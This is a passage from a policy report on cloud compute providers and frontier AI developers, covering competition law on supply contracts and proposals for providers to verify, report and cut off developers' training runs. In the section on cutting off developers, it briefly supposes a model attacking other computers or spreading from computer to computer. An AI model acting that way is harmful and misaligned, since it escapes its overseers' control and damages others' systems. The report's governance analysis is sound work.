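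### What the decisions mean for a provider with no shares

In principle, a pure supply contract can be a merger in Britain. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* interprets the Mistral decision to mean that neither company has to acquire equity in the other if the contract gives one of them a means of influencing the other's key commercial decisions, for example through economic dependence.

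In practice, a provider without shares would need an unusually restrictive contract to gain even material influence, the level below control. The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, despite $13 billion invested and years of exclusivity. The most likely candidate for material influence would be an exclusive supplier of most of a developer's compute that could also veto some of its products or partners.

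SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, provisionally classed as pure supply, meet part of that description. If Bloomberg identified the customer correctly, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, although SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity was probably lower because short-term compute costs more. Azure's share of Mistral's contracted compute was much smaller. But Anthropic has several other suppliers, and the known terms give SpaceX no say in Anthropic's products.

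Elon Musk has claimed that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. If the contract contains such a right, SpaceX could threaten to withdraw compute over how Anthropic designs or releases its models. The CMA could then cite that term as well as a large share of supply.

The four-month limit is another obstacle. A share purchase happens on a particular date, but a developer's dependence on a provider builds up gradually. When the companies announce a contract, there may be too little dependence to review. By the time there is enough, the deadline may have passed, as it had for Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

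### Exclusive dealing in American law

A contract can break American competition law even if the provider has no influence over the developer's other decisions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits a company from acquiring or keeping a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. Section 3 of the Clayton Act specifically restricts exclusive dealing, but it covers only goods, including leased machinery. It might apply to a lease of chips, but an ordinary cloud service would normally fall under the Sherman Act.

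In the leading Supreme Court case, *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), a Florida utility had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Court found the contract lawful despite its length because it closed less than 1 percent of the market to other suppliers.

Courts have since usually required a contract to close about 40 to 50 percent of the market before it breaks section 1. A federal appeals court gave that range in its 2001 decision against Microsoft, adding that a monopolist could break section 2 with less. Applied to the $1.57 trillion of large AI compute contracts that AIStockWire tracked in November 2026, it gives these results:

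| Arrangement | Value | Share of tracked contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's contracts with all buyers | $248 billion | 16% |
| Oracle's contracts, mainly with OpenAI (pure supply as of 2025) | About $300 billion | 19% |
| Hypothetical: one provider supplies everything OpenAI has contracted for | $730 billion | 47% |
| Hypothetical: one provider supplies everything OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted for | $1,402 billion | 89% |

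No provider comes close to the range today, but one exclusive contract with OpenAI could reach it. The result depends heavily on how a court defines the market. If the court counted all AI compute in use, OpenAI and Anthropic would together make up only 15 to 20 percent, based on figures for the end of 2025, so even a provider that had exclusive contracts with both would fall short. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally treated cloud services based on AI chips as a separate market from ordinary cloud computing, but that market still includes many customers besides frontier developers.

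A court can treat a contract as exclusive dealing even if it never uses the word "exclusive". In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), an appeals court upheld a verdict against Eaton, the dominant maker of transmissions for heavy trucks. Eaton had signed contracts of at least five years with all four North American truck makers. The contracts gave them discounts for buying a set share of their transmissions from Eaton, ranging from 70 to 97.5 percent. A cloud provider that signed contracts with similar terms with two or three frontier developers could face a similar case.

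Anthropic's hybrid commitments to its hyperscalers differ because they set a minimum in dollars. Its minimum to Google is about 13 percent of its total purchase and lease obligations, and other suppliers can compete for any growth beyond its minimums. Courts are also more lenient when customers can leave easily. SpaceX's 90-day notice would therefore help it in a competition case, while Amazon's ten-year term with Anthropic would attract closer attention.

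American competition law does much less about hold-up. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging a monopoly price is not unlawful in itself, and that companies seldom have a duty to supply their competitors. A provider that doubled its price at renewal, or kept new chips for its own researchers, would probably be more likely to breach its contract than to violate competition law.

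In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in San Francisco. They alleged that its exclusive supply of compute to OpenAI, under an arrangement that also involved equity, had limited OpenAI's compute and raised the price of ChatGPT. The FTC had reportedly opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that included its cloud business. The agency's January 2025 staff report on cloud partnerships did not accuse any company of breaking the law. No American agency appears to have challenged a pure supply contract with a frontier developer.

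### Dominance and long contracts in European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Most supply contracts are exempt if neither company has more than 30 percent of its market. The exemption does not cover a buyer's promise to get more than 80 percent of its needs from a single supplier for more than five years. Such a promise can still be legal, but the companies would have to justify it. Several of Anthropic's contracts run longer than five years, but none covers close to 80 percent of its needs.

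Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, for example through exclusive contracts or loyalty rebates. Courts presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent and seldom find it below 40. Amazon and Microsoft each have up to 40 percent of British cloud spending, so an authority could not presume that they are dominant. CoreWeave or Lambda would almost certainly not be dominant, however much one customer depended on them.

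A dominant provider in Europe has more duties than one in the United States. It may break the law by charging an unfair price, although authorities rarely bring such cases. It may also have to supply a competitor, but normally only if the competitor can't do without the provider's product. A developer with four cloud suppliers would struggle to show that it can't do without one of them.

Some countries have rules that come closer to covering hold-up. German and French law can protect a business that depends on a particular supplier and has no reasonable alternative, even if that supplier isn't dominant in the wider market. A developer whose software ran on only one provider's chips would have a better case under these rules than under Article 102, though its contract would still need a sufficient connection to Germany or France.

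### Cloud rules in Britain

Britain's digital markets law lets the CMA set rules in advance for a company it designates as having "strategic market status". The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which closed on 31 July 2025, recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for designation. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise either case, citing changes the two companies had made since the investigation, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

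Both companies agreed to remove egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch provider, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also planned products that connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. The CMA expected AI coding agents to make switching easier too, "at least to a degree".

These steps are voluntary. Simon Hansford of the cloud company Civo told The Stack that such commitments are difficult to enforce. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the board's approach "perfectly sensible" and said it helped avoid the unintended effects of a formal remedy.

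The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October 2026 and concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). On 19 November it began gathering evidence on two technical obstacles, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026): the systems that control who may use which cloud resources, and Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many machines.

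The formal British case concerns Microsoft's business software. The CMA proposed on 16 October to designate Microsoft and has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reported that further work could include cloud licensing. The earlier cloud investigation found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged its own Azure customers.

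None of this would do much for a frontier developer. Moving 10 petabytes of data to another cloud at 5 cents per gigabyte would incur $500,000 in egress fees, while Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages that much about every 24 minutes. Windows licences matter even less for training models. The British measures don't address minimum payments and only begin to address the cost of rewriting software.

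### Cloud rules in the European Union

The EU went further on 8 December 2026, when the European Commission named AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and gave them six months to comply (KBY Technologies, *EU Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It had opened its inquiries into the two in November 2025. The Commission said that proprietary technical features lock customers in (Woollacott, *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*, 2026).

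A gatekeeper's duties apply whether or not it owns shares in a customer. It may not use business customers' private data to compete with them, or set disproportionate conditions for ending a service. The data rule addresses the worry that hyperscalers learn from what their customers run, though a developer would still struggle to check that its provider complies.

The designation covers two companies, leaving out Google Cloud, Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds. The DMA protects business customers established in the EU and end users there, so Mistral has a clearer claim to its protection than an American developer renting chips in Texas. In a separate inquiry, also opened in November 2025, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

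The EU Data Act requires cloud companies of every size to remove obstacles to switching and to let customers start a switch on no more than two months' notice. Its ban on switching fees, which starts on 12 January 2027, does not cover early termination penalties, so a developer that left a take-or-pay contract early could probably still owe much of its minimum payment. Some duties also don't apply to services largely custom-built for one customer, which may include the largest AI clusters.

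### Whether merger rules push companies towards contracts

The British decisions give a provider little reason to seek influence through contracts alone in order to avoid merger review. None of the four hybrids went through a full merger review, including one with more than $13 billion invested. A provider that took non-voting shares and avoided exclusivity could expect to stay outside merger control, at least on the 2024 reasoning.

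Companies don't seem to have avoided shares since then. Microsoft invested in Anthropic in November 2025, eight months after the last of the four decisions. Amazon, previously only a supplier to OpenAI, became a shareholder in February 2026. The hyperscalers are buying stakes even though they have the most to fear from competition authorities. The neoclouds face much less risk of a merger review but mostly sell compute without investing, probably because they have no cash to spare.

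There is better evidence that scrutiny affects the terms of hybrids. Microsoft obtained the right to a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, during the CMA's inquiry. It gave up most of its exclusivity six months later. The law firm Macfarlanes also noted that material aspects of the partnership changed during the inquiry. But OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was supplying, which would have been a reason to loosen the exclusivity clause even without an investigation.

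Anthropic's non-voting shares are similarly ambiguous, because they suit both an investor that wants to avoid a merger review and founders who want to keep control. Amazon agreed to them in 2023, before the CMA had decided any of these cases, although Amazon's lawyers may have expected scrutiny.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether merger law has changed the form of these deals. If a provider had planned to buy shares and dropped the idea because its lawyers expected a merger review, its board papers should record that. The CMA and the FTC have collected such papers from the largest cloud companies, but neither has published anything that describes such a case.

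## Whether compute providers can serve as a checkpoint on frontier AI

Competition authorities worry that AI developers depend on too few compute providers, but some AI governance researchers think governments could use that dependence to oversee frontier AI. To find out who is training a very powerful model, a government could ask the few companies with enough chips to rent out. It could also order them to stop supplying a developer that broke the rules.

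*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out this idea in detail. It compares compute providers to banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. Few companies can supply enough compute for frontier AI, and few customers need that much, so the scheme could exempt almost everyone who rents chips.

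### Four roles for a provider

| Role | What the provider does | What it needs to know | Could providers do it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects machines and networks so that nobody steals the models | Who can reach the machines, and any signs of a break-in | Yes against ordinary attackers, no against expert state-backed ones |
| Record keeping | Stores who used how much compute, and when | Customer's identity, payments, chips and hours billed | Yes, and they already did |
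| Verification | Checks what customers say about themselves and their work | Who owns the customer, what it says it is doing, and how it uses chips, power and the network | Probably for identity, amount of compute and broad type of work, but not for code or data |
| Enforcement | Slows, pauses or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | Evidence of a violation, from its own checks or from a government | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model |

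A provider would identify which of its clusters could train a frontier model. Any customer that wanted to use one of these clusters would have to prove its identity and declare its planned use. The provider would compare that declaration with the cluster's activity and ask the customer about any mismatch. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the provider could refer the case to a regulator.

The identity check is called a know-your-customer check, a term borrowed from banking. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed one for American compute providers in 2023. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, providers would report information about the customer, its personnel and its intended uses. With so few customers, a provider could investigate who ultimately owns each one.

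Heim and colleagues suggested that providers hold most of the data themselves and release it to the government only when the law requires, for example after an accident. Providers might have to report every very large training run.

### Counting operations against a threshold

Governments need a simple way to decide which training runs are large enough to matter. Several laws count the arithmetic operations that go into training, because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in models that took a lot of compute. A provider can estimate this number without seeing the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

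operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds

If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second at 40 percent use. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Who has the duty | When the example crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
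| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The model's developer | Day 3 |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | The model's developer | Day 29 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 | The model's developer | Day 29 |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | The developer, or the cloud provider if the customer was foreign | Day 29 |

From the bill alone, the provider can calculate only an upper limit. If it knows that a customer rented the 100,000 chips for 90 days but not how heavily they were used, the customer could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. At 10 percent use, the real figure would be below 10^26. To tell these cases apart, the provider needs measurements from the machines.

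Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. Their figures give about 1.6 × 10^26, so roughly 38,000 chips would be enough. Newer chips are faster. If each chip could perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, 60,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about 23 days at the same utilization.

A customer's total is even less useful to a regulator when the customer is a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic could use the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilization, those would perform 10^26 operations every two and a half days, counting everything from small experiments to answering users' questions. A provider that reported every customer whose total passed 10^26 would report Anthropic constantly without showing whether it was training a new model.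 To show that, the provider would have to work out which operations belonged to one training run.

Thresholds also need updating. Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually covers fewer of them. Heim and colleagues suggested setting the threshold slightly above the compute used to train the largest existing models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so its developers would very likely exceed the threshold.

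### What a provider can see without reading a customer's work

A cloud provider collects a lot of information just to bill its customers and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues based this account on providers' privacy policies, public data and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | What it can show | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, places of access | Who the customer is | Yes |
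| Chips rented, how they are connected, hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one task, and roughly how hard | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity inside each chip and its memory | A closer count of operations | Some do |
| Code, training data, model | What the customer is building | No, by design |

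Training a frontier model tends to produce a recognisable pattern of activity. Tens of thousands of chips run at a steady rate for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals, while little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A service that answers users, by contrast, sends and receives data over the internet all day.

The evidence that software can recognise these patterns comes mainly from small tests. Researchers released data on more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Programs trained on these data could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, so the data were tidier than a commercial cloud's.

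Even 95 percent accuracy could be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which need a report. A program that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so only 28 percent of its warnings would be correct. Asking customers to declare their large jobs would help, because the provider could then investigate only the mismatches between the declarations and the program's results.

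Power data alone cannot show whether a customer is training an AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling also draw a lot of power for long periods. Training has also become harder to recognise because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, which involves the same kind of computing as answering users.

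None of these records would show whether a developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities or trained it on data about viruses. To check today, a provider would have to read the customer's files. Some newer chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that could let a developer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues thought this promising, but nobody had fully tested it for this purpose on commercial systems.

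### Shared clouds, dedicated clusters and developers' own sites

On an ordinary shared cloud, the provider runs software that divides each machine among its customers. That software can measure how heavily each customer uses its share, so the provider can see activity in detail without opening any files.

A frontier developer usually rents a dedicated cluster. It may ask for "bare metal", meaning that it controls all the software on the machines. The provider then can't monitor the machines from inside, though it still controls the network and can measure power use. Because the cluster has only one customer, the provider can also be surer who is responsible for the activity on it.

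When a developer runs its own site, no outside company can check on it. An electricity supplier knows how much power the site draws but not what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover these sites too, and suggested direct inspections and whistleblower protections. The outside partners that will manage Anthropic's dedicated sites could at least confirm how much equipment is there and how much power it uses.

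A checkpoint at cloud providers would leave a large gap. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute, had just under half of the compute available to the five developers with the most. Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI mainly used chips that they or their parent companies owned. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore face much closer scrutiny than Google, which supplies compute to both.

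Work spread over several providers is also harder to count, because each provider sees only its own part. Someone would have to add the parts together for Anthropic, which openly uses several clouds. *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends a system for providers to share information. It would need careful limits, because competition law restricts what rival companies may tell each other about their customers.

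Checking the companies that use finished models would be even harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large customers that train models with the huge number of small, often automated requests a model receives once it is available. People can also run open-weight models on ordinary rented machines or their own. A provider could help a government learn that a frontier model was coming, but would have little control over what people did with the model if its weights were public.

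### Designs since 2024

Later researchers have mostly proposed stricter rules or better measuring tools:

- **Refusing unverified customers.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make providers log all use under a verified identity and deny large amounts of compute to anyone they had not checked.
- **Ruling machines out.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would first exclude computers that could not support a large training run, and then check that the remaining ones were not running one. It uses the size of the run as a stand-in for danger, because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to ban them directly.
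- **Recording network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would tap the traffic of a cluster and preserve evidence for a later inspection. It is still a schematic design, and somebody else would have to decide which uses were allowed.
- **Auditing bills.** *Near-Term Verification Methods* would have auditors compare each customer's bills with the provider's records of which machines it used.

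The last of these could start soonest, because it uses records that providers already have. It would suit a dedicated cluster well, since the auditor could compare the hours billed with the number of chips on site. It would not show what the developer had made with those chips.

### What the law required by late 2026

The United States came closest to imposing a general duty on cloud providers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal had three parts. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers, the government could restrict certain customers or countries, and providers would have to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, compared the identity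 checks to those in other industries.

According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the rule would have required a provider to report training it knew about or knew was highly probable, including when it had deliberately ignored the signs. But the rule would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as only proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order.

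Congress has also considered extending export controls to remote access to advanced chips. American export controls restrict who can buy these chips, but for nearly twenty years cloud companies have understood that renting out computing power does not count as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip might therefore rent the same chip in another country. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no authority to require a licence for this.

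The Remote Access Security Act would supply that authority where the use of an item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported, and it was still going through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, argued that the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly, which may leave gaps. The bill concerns access by foreign adversaries, so it would not create a general check on American developers either.

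One American rule already requires know-your-customer checks, but it applies to data centres in China and Macau. Since 15 January 2026, the US government has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to these destinations case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to screen remote users and limit cloud access. The exporter must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

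In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which places no duty on compute providers. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" for the government to examine powerful models before their release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for AI models.

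The order covers models based on their ability to carry out cyber operations, as measured by classified tests, and sets no compute threshold. A provider therefore could not determine from a count of computing operations alone whether the order covered a customer's model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider effort to protect government systems and improve AI security with private companies.

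Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders also cannot check whether it includes requests for help from cloud companies, but a voluntary framework could not by itself compel them to help.

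European and state laws also place duties on developers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. European data centres above a certain size must report their energy use, but not what each customer uses it for.

California nearly went further with a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to train one, and have a way to shut down those customers' machines quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties on operators. American providers therefore have no general duty to report an American developer's training run, though they could probably already supply much of the information.

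### Confidentiality and rival providers

A developer may reasonably object that reports on its computing would reveal commercial secrets, such as when it was training its next model. But the provider already has that information, so a reporting law would mainly share it with the government. Heim and colleagues proposed limiting this disclosure by having providers report only above a threshold, or when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

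Foreign customers have more reason to worry, since a provider's home government could misuse the system to spy on them. The US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Europe's top court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. One remedy would be for the provider to report to the customer's own government, which could then decide what to share.

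The objection is harder to answer when the provider also trains models. Google, which supplied OpenAI with compute as of 2025 and had no announced stake in it, could ask OpenAI to explain its training plans and call the request a safety check. It would be safer for OpenAI to send its declaration to a regulator or an independent auditor, with Google reporting only the chips and hours it billed.

A provider that competes with its customer might also be too keen to find a violation, because pausing the customer's training run for a month could help the provider's own model reach users first. The provider should therefore not decide alone whether a pause is justified. Heim and colleagues proposed formal rules for cutting off a customer and a way for developers to appeal.

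### Reporting a customer worth billions

Most providers are instead tempted not to report, because a customer that owes them billions may take its next order elsewhere if they report it. Suppose a provider expects $5 billion in profit from a developer and thinks a report would create a 10 percent chance of losing that profit. Reporting then has an expected cost of $500 million. If the regulator discovers only one in five unreported runs, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed $2.5 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice. If spot checks raised the discovery rate to four in five, a penalty just over $625 million would be enough.

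An automatic reporting duty would reduce the problem. If every provider had to report the same kinds of training run, a developer could not avoid a report by switching providers and would have less reason to blame the provider that filed it. Banks file similar routine reports on large cash payments. The duty works less well when the provider must judge whether something looks suspicious.

Take-or-pay contracts may even make it easier for a provider to report truthfully on a developer. A developer that owes a minimum payment until 2033, as Anthropic does to Google under their hybrid arrangement, cannot withdraw that money to punish the provider for a truthful report. SpaceX has more to lose by reporting, because its supply agreements with Anthropic have a short notice period and no disclosed equity. Both providers still risk losing future orders, which may be worth more than the existing contracts.

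### What happened when providers refused service

No compute provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over the safety of its models. But providers have refused other customers, and those cases give some idea of what a checkpoint could do.

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated by reviewing its own business records, including accounts, emails and internal documents, and said it did not open the customer's files. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. It disabled some of the unit's services.

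The case supports the claim that a provider can check an allegation without reading a customer's content. It is much less encouraging about whether providers can detect misuse themselves, because Microsoft acted only after journalists had described what the unit was doing. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article, well before Microsoft cut off the services. The unit was also worth far less to Microsoft than a frontier developer would be.

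Amazon acted faster in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, when AWS suspended the social network Parler for not removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a judge declined to order Amazon to restore service, and the site stayed offline for about a month. A suspension could be even more damaging to a frontier developer on a dedicated cluster, because it would have far more to move, unless it had enough capacity with other providers.

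In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, after the EU sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The dispute concerned office software, but it shows how a provider may have to choose between governments. An American company that enforced safety rules on developers abroad could face the same problem.

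### Whether a provider may cut off a developer on safety grounds

The reported terms of frontier developers' compute contracts do not expressly allow the provider to withdraw because a model is unsafe. AWS's standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to others. This clause could plausibly cover a model that was attacking other companies' computers, but it would be harder to apply to a model that might become dangerous after more training. Frontier developers also negotiate their own terms, so the standard agreement may not apply to them.

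Elon Musk says SpaceX has a broader right, which would let it take back its compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract contained this right. Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

SpaceX is also poorly placed to be a neutral judge. Euronews reported that its chatbot, Grok, generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days in early 2026, as well as images of minors. Regulators on three continents opened investigations. SpaceX might also want the chips back for Grok, so a developer would struggle to tell a sincere safety decision from a commercial one.

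Governments could reduce this danger by specifying in writing when a provider must act. For example, a provider might refuse to start a very large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the regulator. The provider would not have to judge whether the model is good for humanity. If it suspected a violation during training, slowing or pausing one job would do less harm than closing the whole account. A pause is also easier to reverse if the provider was wrong.

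In an emergency, such as a model spreading from computer to computer, a provider could not wait weeks for an appeal, so it would need the power to act first and explain afterwards. But it could do enormous damage if it misread the evidence. Requiring an independent review within a day or two would limit the harm without preventing a quick response.

### Whether a provider with shares would report differently

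Heim and colleagues worried most about providers that are part of an AI developer or have close financial ties to one. They named Microsoft's hybrid arrangement with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Both partners gain from rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong reason to agree on a false report.

Owning shares in a developer can make an honest report much more expensive for a compute provider. Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, so a 10 percent stake in a company that size would be worth $150 billion. If a report delayed a model and lowered the share price by 1 percent, the provider would lose $1.5 billion, on top of the $500 million in expected lost business from the earlier example. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter silence would rise from $2.5 billion to $10 billion.

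But hiding a violation could cost a shareholder more than reporting it. If the violation came out later and the share price fell by 10 percent, the same provider would lose $15 billion. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for reporting at once. A shareholder that expects to be caught would therefore report even without a penalty, but one that thinks discovery is unlikely has a strong reason to keep quiet.

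An investor may also be able to raise a concern privately with the developer's managers, as Amazon and Google could through the consultation rights they had in 2024. That might fix a problem faster than a report would, but it might also leave the government unaware of it.

Removing the shares would not make a provider impartial, as these examples show:

| Provider and developer | Reason to stay silent | Reason to be too harsh |
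|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, hybrid | Shares and a large contract | Amazon builds rival models, but would lose as a shareholder |
| SpaceX and Anthropic, provisionally pure supply | More than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | A delay could help Grok |
| Nscale and Anthropic, pure supply on the reported terms | 43 percent of the value of its long-term contracts | Little, since it has no frontier model |
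| Google and its own AI researchers, no outside contract | Any delay hurts its own products | None |

The provider that seems most neutral, a neocloud with no shares in the developer and no models of its own, could also be the one least able to withstand losing the developer as a customer. A larger provider without shares could more easily withstand the loss, but it might compete with the developer. On incentives alone, the best company to report on developers would have many customers, no frontier models and no stake in any developer. None of the largest suppliers fits that description well. Oracle comes fairly close, but OpenAI accounts for a large part of its backlog.

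Nobody can yet compare how providers with and without shares in AI developers behave, because there is no general reporting scheme for frontier developers. If there were, regulators could audit a random sample of training runs and see whether providers with shares missed more of them. They would have to compare providers of similar size, since a small provider might miss a run for lack of staff.

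Until then, an independent auditor would be safer than relying on either kind of provider. Under the January 2026 export rule, a laboratory must confirm the performance of certain chips before they can go to China, and it may not have an ownership stake or other financial interest in any company involved in the sale. A government could require the same financial independence of whoever checks a provider's records of a frontier training run.
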